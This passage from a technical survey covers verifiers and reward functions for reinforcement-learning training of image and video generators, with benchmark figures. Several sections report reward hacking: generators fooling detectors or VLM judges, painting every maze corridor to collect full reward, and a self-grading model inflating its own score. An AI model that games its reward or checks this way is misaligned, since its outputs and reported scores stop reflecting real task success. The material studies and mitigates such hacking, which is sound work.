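where $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that would correct the text in the picture, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the requested text. A sign that should read "COFFEE" but reads "COFEE" needs one change, so it gets 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The rule is exact, but the software might read a malformed letter as the intended one. The reward also ignores everything in the picture except the lettering.

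#### Object detectors

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt built the best-known detector-based benchmark, *GenEval* (2023). Its 553 short prompts fall into six categories: single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colours, positions, and the colours of two objects at once. Kamath, Chang and colleagues describe the scoring in *GenEval 2* (2025). A detector trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, outlines the objects. CLIP then identifies each object's colour with the background masked out, and a program compares the boxes around two objects to check, for instance, whether one is above the other. Each picture passes or fails, and the overall score is the plain average of the six categories' accuracies, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026).

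These rules cause some errors. A suitcase under a table overlaps the table's box, so the program would probably reject a correct picture. If an object has holes, some of the background stays in the crop and can change the colour that CLIP picks.

When GenEval came out, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures. To see whether this still held, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgements on pictures from eight generators. The table shows the percentage of pictures judged correct for five of these generators.

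| Generator | GenEval's detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The detector underrates the newest generators by up to 17.7 points, and it ranks Qwen-Image above Gemini, while people rank Gemini higher. Newer generators produce images that look less like COCO photographs. COCO usually shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector labeled a table drawn by Bagel, a 2025 generator, as a bench.

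*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar result for its own system. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 of them correct. The review left out accepted pictures, so it doesn't measure how many incorrect ones the detector accepts, and GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too. Wrongly rejecting correct pictures lowers a good generator's benchmark score, and in training it would also push the generator towards pictures that resemble COCO photographs.

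#### Vision-language models

Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with a VLM in their benchmark GenEval 2. Each of its 800 prompts combines 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs", for example, has three atoms. A template turns each atom into a question, and the VLM gives a probability for the right answer. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, averages these probabilities.

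Suppose the VLM gives three atoms a probability of 0.95 and the fourth 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.74, which suggests a mostly correct picture. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is 0.54. The geometric mean penalises a single failure more, which suits a benchmark where a picture is correct only if every atom is. With it, a correct picture scores higher than a wrong one 94.5% of the time. Asking the same VLM a single question about the whole prompt achieves 92.4%.

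The score still overestimates how many pictures are correct. It gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, but people judged only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. VLMs also become outdated. When the VLM answered one question about the whole prompt, it agreed with people less on generators released after it. Asking separate questions instead reduced this decline, at least over the year or so that the researchers could test.

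When people judged images generated from GenEval 2 prompts, the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If errors were independent, 85.3% accuracy per atom would give about 38% for prompts of these lengths, so most of the gap could come from errors on individual atoms adding up.

#### Partial credit for sub-questions

GenEval 2 can generate its questions from templates because it also generates the prompts. For prompts from real users, a model has to identify the requirements. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLM to split a prompt into $K$ yes-or-no sub-questions, answer each one for the picture, and report the share answered yes.

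They argue that this works better for reinforcement learning than a single verdict on the whole prompt, because a single verdict gives the same reward to a picture with one mistake and a picture with five. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a generated picture satisfies exactly $k$ sub-questions. Among pairs of pictures that differ in quality, a single verdict puts the better one ahead with probability

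$$\frac{2\,q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

The numerator is the chance that exactly one picture in the pair is perfect, and the denominator is the chance that the two satisfy different numbers of sub-questions. If a picture has probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 of satisfying none, one, two and three of three sub-questions, the result is 0.18/0.66, or 27%. The share of satisfied sub-questions would order every such pair correctly, but only if the verifier answered every sub-question correctly.

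The verifier was first trained on a stronger model's examples of how to split prompts. In the reinforcement learning stage, it got a reward for each correct yes or no, and a separate reward of one minus the error in its overall score. On ViVerBench, a test of judging images, accuracy rose from 65.4% for the VLM before this training to 68.4%. A verifier trained in the same two stages to give single verdicts reached 67.2%, so splitting the prompt added only 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy was still only 55.9% on counting and 46.6% on mazes. For mazes and Sudoku puzzles, comparing the picture with a correct reference picture gave more reliable rewards.

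Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that a single overall score often fails to balance the requested change against keeping the rest of the picture, so they used separate checks in Edit-R1, the image-editing recipe described above. To make the checks demanding, they had GPT-4o select difficult edits for half of the training requests, such as those with several steps or precise positions.

### Training with GenEval and text rewards

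Liu and colleagues used GenEval's detector both to compute rewards during training and to test the generator. For counting prompts, the reward was one minus the relative error, so drawing three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. For colours and positions, the generator got part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or position. The researchers built the training prompts from GenEval's templates, excluded any in the test set, and used more prompts from the categories in which the generator was weakest.

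The training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, above the 84% reported for GPT-4o. Accuracy on positions rose from 24% to 99%, and accuracy on counting rose from 50% to 95%. In a separate run with the text reward, text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

The table shows how the look of the pictures changed on other prompts, with and without the KL penalty. Higher is better in every column.

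| Training | Task score | Aesthetic score | Freedom from distortion (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% (GenEval), 59% (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward, with penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval reward, no penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Text reward, with penalty | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |

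Without the penalty, the generator reached the same GenEval score, but its pictures were much worse. The reward didn't discourage this because the detector doesn't check whether a picture looks good. With the penalty, picture quality hardly changed, although some prompts still led to reward hacking.

The gains extended beyond the training prompts. After training on 60 kinds of object, the generator's score on 20 others rose from 64% to 90%. After training on counts of two to four, its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, its score for positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for textures fell slightly. The generator must have learned something general about arranging objects. But the detector that supplied the reward also produced the 95% score, so some of the gain could come from drawing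 objects that this detector recognises easily.

### Verifiable Visual Rewards

Li and colleagues removed the learned parts from the verifier. Their Verifiable Visual Rewards use prompts that describe coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background, which are simple enough for a Python program to check the images from their pixels alone.

#### Generating the tasks

Writing random requirements would produce impossible tasks. A picture can have A contain B, B contain C, or C contain A, and it can satisfy any two of these, but not all three together. Li and colleagues avoid this by starting from a finished scene:

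1. A program places shapes on a canvas and gives each one a colour and a size.
2. It lists every requirement in its library that is true of this scene, such as "more cyan circles than yellow squares".
3. It selects some of them. The scene satisfies them all, so they can't contradict each other.
4. Templates turn the selected requirements into a prompt.

To test each task, the program then draws the scene and checks that the verifier accepts the drawing. Next, it changes one requirement and checks that the verifier rejects the same drawing. All 10,000 tasks in the main benchmark passed both tests. However, the drawings are clean, so these tests are weaker evidence of how the verifier handles the shading and blurred edges of generated pictures.

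Each task has a complexity score, which is the sum of the contributions from its requirements. Most requirements contribute $1 + \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of shapes involved. For example, a purple circle below a yellow square scores 8. The colour, shape and count of each object contribute 1 each, for a total of 6, and the position contributes 2 because it involves two shapes. Scores in the main benchmark go up to 48.

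#### Reading shapes from pixels

The verifier first makes a mask for each of the eight colours, using fixed thresholds for hue and contrast. Pixels of the same colour that touch, even at a corner, form one candidate object. The verifier then classifies each object as a circle, square or triangle from its proportions, its convexity and the fraction of its bounding box that it fills. An upright square fills its box completely, a circle fills 79% and a triangle 50%. Finally, the verifier matches the objects to those in the prompt by colour and shape.

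Each type of requirement has its own short function. To check that group 1 is left of group 2, the function subtracts the average horizontal position of group 1 from that of group 2. If the difference is $\delta$ and the required margin is $m$, the requirement passes when $\delta \geq m$, and the partial credit is

$$q = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\delta}{m}\right)\right)$$

With a margin of 12 pixels, a circle centred 6 pixels to the left of a square fails but scores 0.5. A circle to the right of the square scores 0. Because the function uses averages, two circles at 100 and 200 pixels would count as left of a square at 170, even though one is to its right. The library has a separate requirement that all the shapes in one group be left of those in the other, so somebody still has to choose what "left of" should mean, even though the program is exact.

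#### Exact and partial reward

The benchmark uses an exact score, which is 1 if every requirement passes and 0 otherwise. Training uses a partial one:

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \prod_a d_a, \qquad r_{\text{dense}} = \psi \sum_a w_a\, q_a$$

Here $d_a$ is 1 if requirement $a$ passes and 0 if it fails, $q_a$ is its partial credit and $w_a$ is a fixed weight. The factor $\psi$, between 0 and 1, lowers the reward when the generator satisfies an easy requirement and neglects the others. Both scores include the background colour and a rule against extra objects, so the generator can't pass by filling the canvas with every possible shape.

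Partial credit matters because the starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, solved only 2.8% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, about half of all groups of 24 pictures would contain no correct one, and the exact reward would give GRPO no training signal from those groups. On the more complex tasks, nearly every group would lack a correct picture.

#### Results

Li and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train two copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one on 100,000 easy tasks, with a complexity of at most 20, and the other on 100,000 tasks with the same mix of complexity as the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of benchmark tasks solved.

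| Complexity | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on the benchmark's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2.8 | 28.3 | 46.6 |
| 21–26 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 45.6 |
| 26–31 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 38.4 |
| 31–48 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

Training on easy tasks helped somewhat with harder ones. On tasks beyond its training range, the model trained on easy tasks closed 79% of the gap to the other model in partial credit for counts, but only 55% of the gap in how often it got every count in a picture right. Easy tasks seem to make the generator more reliable at meeting single requirements, but it needs training on crowded scenes to meet many at once.

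More surprisingly, training on coloured shapes improved ordinary pictures. The easy-task model's GenEval score rose from 0.616 to 0.729, mostly because it got positions and counts right more often. Its text accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.587, although none of the training tasks involved text. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred its pictures to the original model's in 71.6% of comparisons. The researchers put this figure between 66% and 77%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

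Two automatic scores for appearance fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.294 on HPSv2.1, an older relative of HPSv3, and from 5.52 to 5.48 on the aesthetic score. A likely reason is that the model picked up the flat style of its training tasks. In one picture, it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading, much like the shapes in those tasks. Combining the easy tasks with GenEval 2 rewards restored the shading and raised both scores above the original model's. People preferred images from this mixture to images from training on GenEval 2 alone in 58.6% of comparisons. Combining the easy tasks with a text reward instead lowered text accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%, because the generator saw fewer text prompts.

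Pixel programs are a useful addition to learned rewards but can't replace them. The current tasks cover three shapes, eight colours and plain backgrounds, and Li and colleagues trained only one generator with one algorithm. They suggest that the same requirements could apply to image editing.

Complex tasks are still hard for the best commercial systems. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 solves 86.9% of the main benchmark, so the researchers made 720 harder tasks with complexities from 45 to 80. The newer GPT-Image-2.5 solves 21.4% of these, and 7.9% of the hardest third. Overall, the commercial models tested met 95% of requirements about an object's colour or shape, but only 31% of requirements that two groups have the same number of objects.

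### The cost of verifier errors

As with the maze videos, a verifier's mistakes matter most when the generator rarely succeeds. Suppose a share $p$ of pictures is correct and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the correct pictures and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted pictures that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

At the starting success rate of 2.8%, 28 of every 1,000 pictures are correct. A fairly good learned verifier that accepts 95% of correct pictures and 5% of wrong ones would accept about 27 of the correct pictures and about 49 of the 972 wrong ones. About 65% of its approvals would therefore go to wrong pictures. To bring this share below 10%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.3% of wrong pictures.

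The problem shrinks as the generator improves. With the same verifier, 12% of approvals would be wrong at a generator success rate of 28.3%, and 6% at 46.6%.

Training can still work when the verifier approves some wrong pictures. If it misjudges a random 5% of pictures, the average reward is $0.05 + 0.90p$, where $p$ is the true success rate. The reward still rises with $p$, so the generator learns in the right direction, but more slowly. A verifier that always accepts one particular kind of wrong picture does more harm. That kind might make up only 5% of the wrong pictures at the start, but the generator can get full reward by drawing nothing else.

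### Reward hacking in image training

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in several kinds of reward. In three separate runs, they trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small public image generator, with rewards from HPS (a model of human preferences), an object detector, and a VLM that judges whether a picture fits the prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector.

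Each reward mainly improved the measures closest to it. Training with HPS produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that matched the prompt less well, and its scores collapsed after about 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or the VLM produced simple scenes with the objects in the middle, and the pictures became less varied and realistic. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier gains, but the pictures were still over-saturated.

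All four runs also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues compared rewards on 202 pairs of pictures, one with a visible flaw and one without. A reward unaffected by flaws would score 50%, because ties counted as half.

| Reward | Prefers the picture without the flaw | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 42% | 0 |
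| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| VLM judging fit to the prompt | 56% | 149 |
| Object detector | 58% | 143 |
| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 80% | 2 |

The detector gave most pairs equal scores because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. Those scores are correct for object detection, but they don't penalise the generator for bending rackets, so it may learn to do so if that makes any other part of the task easier.

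The last row is the researchers' remedy. They ask an existing VLM whether the picture contains unrealistic flaws, and the reward is the probability that it answers no. They used about 200 pictures with and without flaws to find a good wording for the question. The table shows how adding this reward changed the results on WISE, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. The untrained generator scored 0.355 for realism and 0.379 for aesthetics.

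| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| VLM judging fit to the prompt | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

Realism rose in every case, though aesthetics fell somewhat in the runs that used HPS. However, even the runs without ArtifactReward scored above the untrained generator for realism, which fits poorly with the claim that they made pictures less realistic. Either the AI judge misses many of the flaws, or other improvements outweighed them. ArtifactReward is also a learned judge, and it still scores the flawed picture higher in 39 of 202 pairs, so longer training could exploit its weaknesses too.

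Developers can also stop training before the pictures deteriorate. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this limits the damage without removing its cause, as with over-optimisation in language models.

A separate judge can help detect the problem. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) describes an evaluation in which two VLMs answer the same questions about each picture, so a gain that appears in only one VLM's answers is suspect. One of the VLMs also answers four questions about styles that the prompt didn't request, because a generator may learn to add a sunset, for example, to every picture if its judge gives pictures with sunsets higher scores. The paper estimates that with one picture per prompt, a score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a random error of about 1.3 points. Averaging four pictures per prompt reduces the error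 to 0.6, so this kind of repetition is needed to measure gains of a point or two reliably.

### Generators that grade themselves

Some recent models can both generate images and answer questions about them, so they could judge their own images without a separate judge model. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) tested this with Scale-RAE. The reward was the model's own score for answering "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt.

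The model's reward rose while its pictures got worse. In one version, the researchers froze the judging part of the model and trained only the generator. The GenEval score still fell by 7.6 points, because the generator produced wrong pictures that the frozen judge scored highly. In the other version, the judge shared weights with the generator, so each update to the generator also changed the judge, and the score fell by 9.4 points. On a fixed set of good and bad pictures, the shared judge's chance of scoring the good one higher fell from 81% to 63%.

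The pictures remained sharp and varied, so a person glancing at them might not notice that they did not match the prompt. For example, a white truck became a van, and a cat that should have looked out of a window looked at the viewer.

The frozen judge also became outdated as the generator changed. Its correlation with a panel of three outside preference models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped briefly, but less each time, and after five rounds the correlation recovered only to 0.19.

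Chen and Pan found a fix that needs few outside scores. They let the judge change with the generator for the first 250 steps and then froze it. After that, the outside panel scored about one picture in 16, mostly those on which the frozen judge and the still-changing shared version disagreed. They used the panel's scores to correct the model's own. This gave better results on two benchmarks than having the panel score every picture, and it also worked on a second model, Show-o2. The panel consists of the same kind of preference models that Hong and colleagues found to overlook malformed objects, so the fix probably wouldn't prevent those.

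### Selecting pictures without training

A verifier can also replace the reward model in best-of-n sampling by picking a picture that passes, or it can send the failures back for revision. *RAISE* (2026) describes a system that works out a prompt's requirements, checks each picture against them and tries changes until they are met, spending more effort on difficult prompts. It reached 0.94 on GenEval, about the same as the generator trained with Flow-GRPO. It averaged 7.3 VLM calls per prompt, while a comparable method needed 64.

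A verifier can be simpler when it is used to select images than when it is used for training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that a pass-or-fail judgment is often enough to decide whether an image needs more work, even though it makes a poor reward for training.

But wrong approvals harm selection more directly. Suppose a generator succeeds 2.8% of the time on every prompt and draws 64 pictures. With an exact verifier, the user gets a correct picture 84% of the time. With the verifier that accepts 95% of correct pictures and 5% of wrong ones, nearly every batch contains an approved picture, but a randomly chosen approved picture is correct only 35% of the time, and drawing more pictures doesn't raise that rate. If the generator already succeeds 63% of the time, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did on GenEval, a picture approved by the same verifier would be correct 97% of the time.

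## Automatic verifiers for video generators

A generated video can end correctly even if something impossible happens along the way. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto marked squares, the last frame might show every box in place because one slid through a wall. To catch the mistake, a verifier has to track the boxes through the whole video and check every move.

This makes small reading errors more serious. Suppose a solution has 60 moves, and the program that tracks the boxes reads each move correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will read all 60 correctly only 55% of the time. A verifier that accepts only a perfect record would reject nearly half of correct videos, while one that rewards the share of legal moves would give them an average reward of about 0.99.

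Videos also take much longer to generate than images. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (Ni, Qiu et al., 2026) reports that MiniMax-H3, a video model with 33 billion parameters, takes 164 seconds per video on an A100 GPU. At that speed, generating a group of 16 videos for one prompt takes 44 minutes, and reinforcement learning needs many such groups.

### Puzzles with known rules

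*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* describes VideoRLVR, a method for training a video generator on three kinds of puzzle. In a maze, the generator has to draw a path from the start to the goal without crossing a wall. In FlowFree, it has to join each pair of coloured dots with a path of the same colour, and the paths must fill the grid without overlapping. In Sokoban, the character can push boxes but can't pull them, so a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

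A program creates each puzzle together with a solution. For FlowFree, it draws a path that visits every cell of the grid, then cuts the path into pieces. Each piece becomes the solution for one colour, and its two ends become the dots of that colour. For mazes and Sokoban, a search algorithm finds the solution. The researchers made 10,000 puzzles of each kind for training and 1,000 for testing.

They started with Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a public 5-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it for five passes over videos of the solutions. They then trained it with GRPO for one more pass, adding noise to the flow model's steps as Flow-GRPO does for images. At 16 videos per puzzle, one pass through 30,000 puzzles comes to 480,000 generated videos.

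#### Rewards for partial progress

Few videos solve a hard puzzle completely, so the reward also measures progress:

$$R_{\text{maze}} = R_{\text{connected}} \cdot R_{\text{walls}}$$

$$R_{\text{FlowFree}} = 0.35\,R_{\text{dots}} + 0.30\,R_{\text{regions}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{filled}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{paths}}$$

$$R_{\text{Sokoban}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{boxes}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{moves}}$$

The maze reward multiplies two scores. One measures whether the path links the start to the goal, and the other falls when the path crosses walls. A path that scores 1 for connection and 0.2 for walls gets a reward of 0.2, whereas averaging would give 0.6. Multiplying therefore keeps the reward low for a shortcut through the walls.

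The FlowFree reward adds up four measures: whether the original dots remain, whether each colour forms a connected region, how much of the grid the paths fill, and whether each path runs from dot to dot. A video that leaves the puzzle untouched earns at least 0.35 for keeping the dots. The Sokoban reward gives half its weight to boxes on their targets and half to the share of legal moves. Sokoban is the only puzzle for which the researchers describe a success test that covers every frame. In the other two puzzles, the finished path stays visible, so the last frame contains most of what the program needs.

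#### Training only the early steps

The generator uses 20 denoising steps. VideoRLVR adds noise and computes gradients only in the first 10, which mostly set the layout. The generator still completes all 20 steps for every video because the verifier can only check finished videos.

On mazes, this cut the time for each training update by 40%, from 156 to 93.5 seconds, and the success rate was 72.2% instead of 72.3%. The result fits Newman and colleagues' finding that the path a video model generates through a maze is set early in denoising. But the researchers made this comparison only on mazes. A task that depends on fine detail, such as whether two objects touch, might need training in the later steps too.

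#### Results

The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved with one video each.

| Model | Mazes | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, untuned | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Five passes of supervised tuning | 66.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Ten passes of supervised tuning | 69.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Five passes, then reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Veo 3.1, without training on the puzzles | 26.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

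On mazes, the model scored 66.1 after supervised tuning and 72.2 after reinforcement learning was added. Five more passes of supervised tuning closed about half of that gap, which left reinforcement learning 3.2 points ahead. This lead is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because on 1,000 test mazes two equally good models could differ by about 4 points by chance.

The results on the harder puzzles are more convincing. Longer supervised tuning made almost no difference, while reinforcement learning more than tripled the success rate on FlowFree and doubled it on Sokoban. But the trained model still failed on more than 90% of these puzzles.

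The untuned model solved none of the 3,000 puzzles, which limits the comparison with language models. DeepSeek-AI could train R1-Zero without demonstrations because its base model already solved some AIME problems. Veo 3 solved most of its much smaller mazes within ten attempts, so it is probably a better starting point than this small public model.

The researchers also gave the mazes to language models. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 66.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.0%, which the researchers take as a sign that generating a path visually can work better than reasoning in language. But the video model, unlike the language models, had trained on 10,000 mazes from the same program.

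#### Transfer to other tasks

The researchers tested whether the training helped with unfamiliar tasks on the Very Big Video Reasoning suite (VBVR; Wang et al., 2026), which provides both training data and a benchmark. The benchmark's unfamiliar tasks cover abstraction, knowledge, perception, spatial reasoning and transformations. VideoRLVR scored 60.2, compared with 26.2 for what the paper calls the 5B baseline.

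That baseline is CogVideoX1.5, a different model. The comparison leaves out both the untuned Wan model and the version with only supervised tuning, so we can't tell from it how much reinforcement learning contributed. A larger Wan model with 14 billion parameters scored 32.9 before tuning, so the smaller one probably didn't start near 60. The puzzle training probably helped, but most of the benefit may have come from the supervised stage, since supervised tuning on VBVR's own data raised the 14-billion-parameter model to 61.0.

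### Groups without a single success

With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every video fails. With a success rate of 2.4% and 16 independent videos per group, the share of such groups is

$$(1 - 0.024)^{16} \approx 0.68$$

The model would therefore learn nothing from about 68% of the groups. At the 66.1% success rate on mazes, however, almost every group would contain both successes and failures.

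*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* tests this all-or-nothing reward. Over 1,000 updates, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, slightly above the 72.2% reached with partial credit. On FlowFree, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The paper reports the same problem on Sokoban but gives no figures for it.

The 68% can't fully explain the failure on FlowFree, because the other 32% of groups should have produced some progress. The successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles. If the model solved 5% of the puzzles about half the time and the rest never, its average success rate would still be about 2.4%, but 95% of groups would contain no success. The remaining groups would only train it on puzzles it could already solve.

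Larger groups would help only if every puzzle had some chance of success, and they would take a lot of compute. Even with a 2.4% chance on every puzzle, a developer would need 95 videos per puzzle to bring the share of groups without a success below 10%. Partial credit takes much less compute, because it can rank 16 failed videos by how close they came to solving the puzzle.

Partial credit gives the generator more ways to earn reward without solving the task. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the model learned to colour every corridor of a maze. This linked the start to the goal and crossed no walls, so it earned the full reward. The KL penalty prevented this, and a rule against colouring cells off the path would be another remedy.

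### Wan-R1

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to the same 5-billion-parameter Wan model, using VR-Bench, a set of puzzles that includes Sokoban and four kinds of maze. The results table for VideoRLVR also lists a model called Wan-R1, but that one had only supervised tuning. It appears to be Liu and colleagues' starting model, which they call Wan-SFT.

In these puzzles, an object such as a coloured ball moves through the maze. The verifier tracks it from frame to frame, turns its positions into a series of steps and compares them with the shortest route. The reward is

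$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{exact}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{progress}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fidelity}}$$

$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 only if every step is right. $R_{\text{progress}}$ is the share of the route that the ball completes before its first wrong step. $R_{\text{fidelity}}$ measures how well the maze keeps its original appearance, so that the generator can't earn a high reward by removing a wall. If the ball goes wrong on the seventh of ten steps and the fidelity is 0.95, the reward is 0.3 for progress plus 0.19 for fidelity, or 0.49.

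| Puzzle | Exact route, supervised | Exact route, after RL | Reached goal, supervised | Reached goal, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| Maze with traps | 38.9% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the videos reached the goal. It made the model much more likely to take the right route on most puzzles, but results on irregular mazes got worse, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent improvement.

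The Sokoban result is also harder to interpret because fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. Fidelity has a weight of only 0.2, so this drop lowers the reward by about 0.04, while an exact solution adds at least 0.3. Some of the improvement may have come from videos that altered the board.

The skill didn't carry over well to other kinds of maze. A model trained on 3D mazes took the exact route in 94.4% of them, but in only 6.9% of irregular mazes and none of the regular ones. Results on harder puzzles of the same kind were mixed. When models were trained only on easy puzzles, the share of hard 3D mazes in which they took the exact route rose from 4.2% with supervised tuning to 91.7% with reinforcement learning, but the share for hard irregular mazes fell from 54.2% to 20.8%.

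#### A vision-language model as judge

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the tracking program with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a public general-purpose vision-language model, using its judgment of whether each video solved the maze as the reward. The exact-route rate on regular mazes fell to 11.1%, compared with 33.3% before reinforcement learning. The generator had learned to show a ball moving smoothly and purposefully along the wrong path. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches, and its output described the video as free of them.

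This was a single, fairly small judge, and a stronger one might do better. But Ni and colleagues found similar weaknesses in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of about the same size, even without a generator training against it. When it picked the best of ten maze videos, its choice was valid 53.3% of the time. A single video from the same generator was valid 59.1% of the time, so picking at random would have been better.

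The paper on Wan-R1 also argues that all-or-nothing rewards give too little signal, but its figures for regular mazes don't support this. Training on exact matches alone reached 58.3%, and the combined reward reached 61.1%. These percentages would fit a test set of 72 mazes, in which case the difference is two mazes. With a starting success rate of one in three, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. An all-or-nothing reward should therefore work, as it did for VideoRLVR's mazes.

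Supervised tuning was essential, however. When Liu and colleagues skipped it, the trained model never took the exact route.

### What video judges miss

*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) tested which mistakes vision-language models can detect. One task is a shell game, in which an object is hidden under one of three cups and the cups change places. The model has to decide whether a written list of the object's positions matches the video. Some of the wrong lists give the wrong starting cup, while others are wrong only between the first and last positions.

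For the combinations of model and task that met the researchers' criteria, the models scored the correct list higher than one with a wrong start 85 to 96% of the time. When only the middle was wrong, this fell to 46 to 58%, about the same as guessing. Puzzle videos begin with a given first frame, and a generator can learn what a solved puzzle looks like, so many of the errors that matter are likely to be in the middle, where these judges are weakest.

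Letting the judge write out its reasoning helped in some cases. Weng and Huang made pairs of videos with the same first and last frames, along with two lists, each correct for only one of the videos. A model succeeded if it chose the right list for both videos, which would happen 25% of the time if it guessed independently for each. Without written reasoning, four models succeeded on 2 to 9% of pairs, because they usually gave the same answer for both videos. With reasoning, they succeeded on 100%, 90%, 70% and 25% of pairs.

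These videos show each event clearly, often with a printed label. In ordinary footage, where the judge first has to find the event, reasoning brought no significant improvement. When one of the two options was that the event never happened, reasoning lowered the accuracy of two models by about 23 points, because they often missed the event and then chose that option.

The test also affects which judge a developer would choose. InternVL, one of the models, was best at rejecting false claims that an event never happened, but it rejected 75% of them without seeing the video. Other wrong descriptions kept the event but changed a detail, which was the most common kind of error in a sample of another model's answers. A developer who chose the judge by its results on denied events would lose 8.9 points of accuracy on these descriptions.

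Best-of-n selection also helped less with the wrong choice. When the judges picked among five answers to questions about videos, accuracy rose from 44% to about 53% with Qwen, the better choice, but only to about 48% with InternVL.

Weng and Huang tested fixed judges on existing videos. They did not train a generator against these judges, and doing so would probably make the judges' weaknesses more harmful.

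### Agreement among a model's own videos

Ni and colleagues tried to do without both judges and reference answers. They had MiniMax-H3 generate several videos for the same prompt, extracted an answer from each and took a vote. If wrong answers differ from video to video and right ones recur, the winning answer is probably correct.

The experiments used three tasks. In visual search, the model puts a blue dot on a particular object, or leaves the picture unchanged if the object isn't there. In the mazes, a character has to reach a gift without stepping into holes. In segmentation, the model colours the object that a phrase describes. A separate program reads the answer from each video, for example by tracking the character or finding the blue dot.

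The researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers with enough agreement. They then fixed a set of winning answers and used reinforcement learning to reward videos that matched them. The segmentation score below measures overlap with the correct region on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Visual search | Valid maze paths | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video, before training | 48.4% | 59.1% | 0.402 |
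| Vote among ten videos, before training | 98.7% | 82.2% | 0.497 |
| One video, after fine-tuning | 78.2% | 66.1% | 0.473 |
| One video, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 0.582 |

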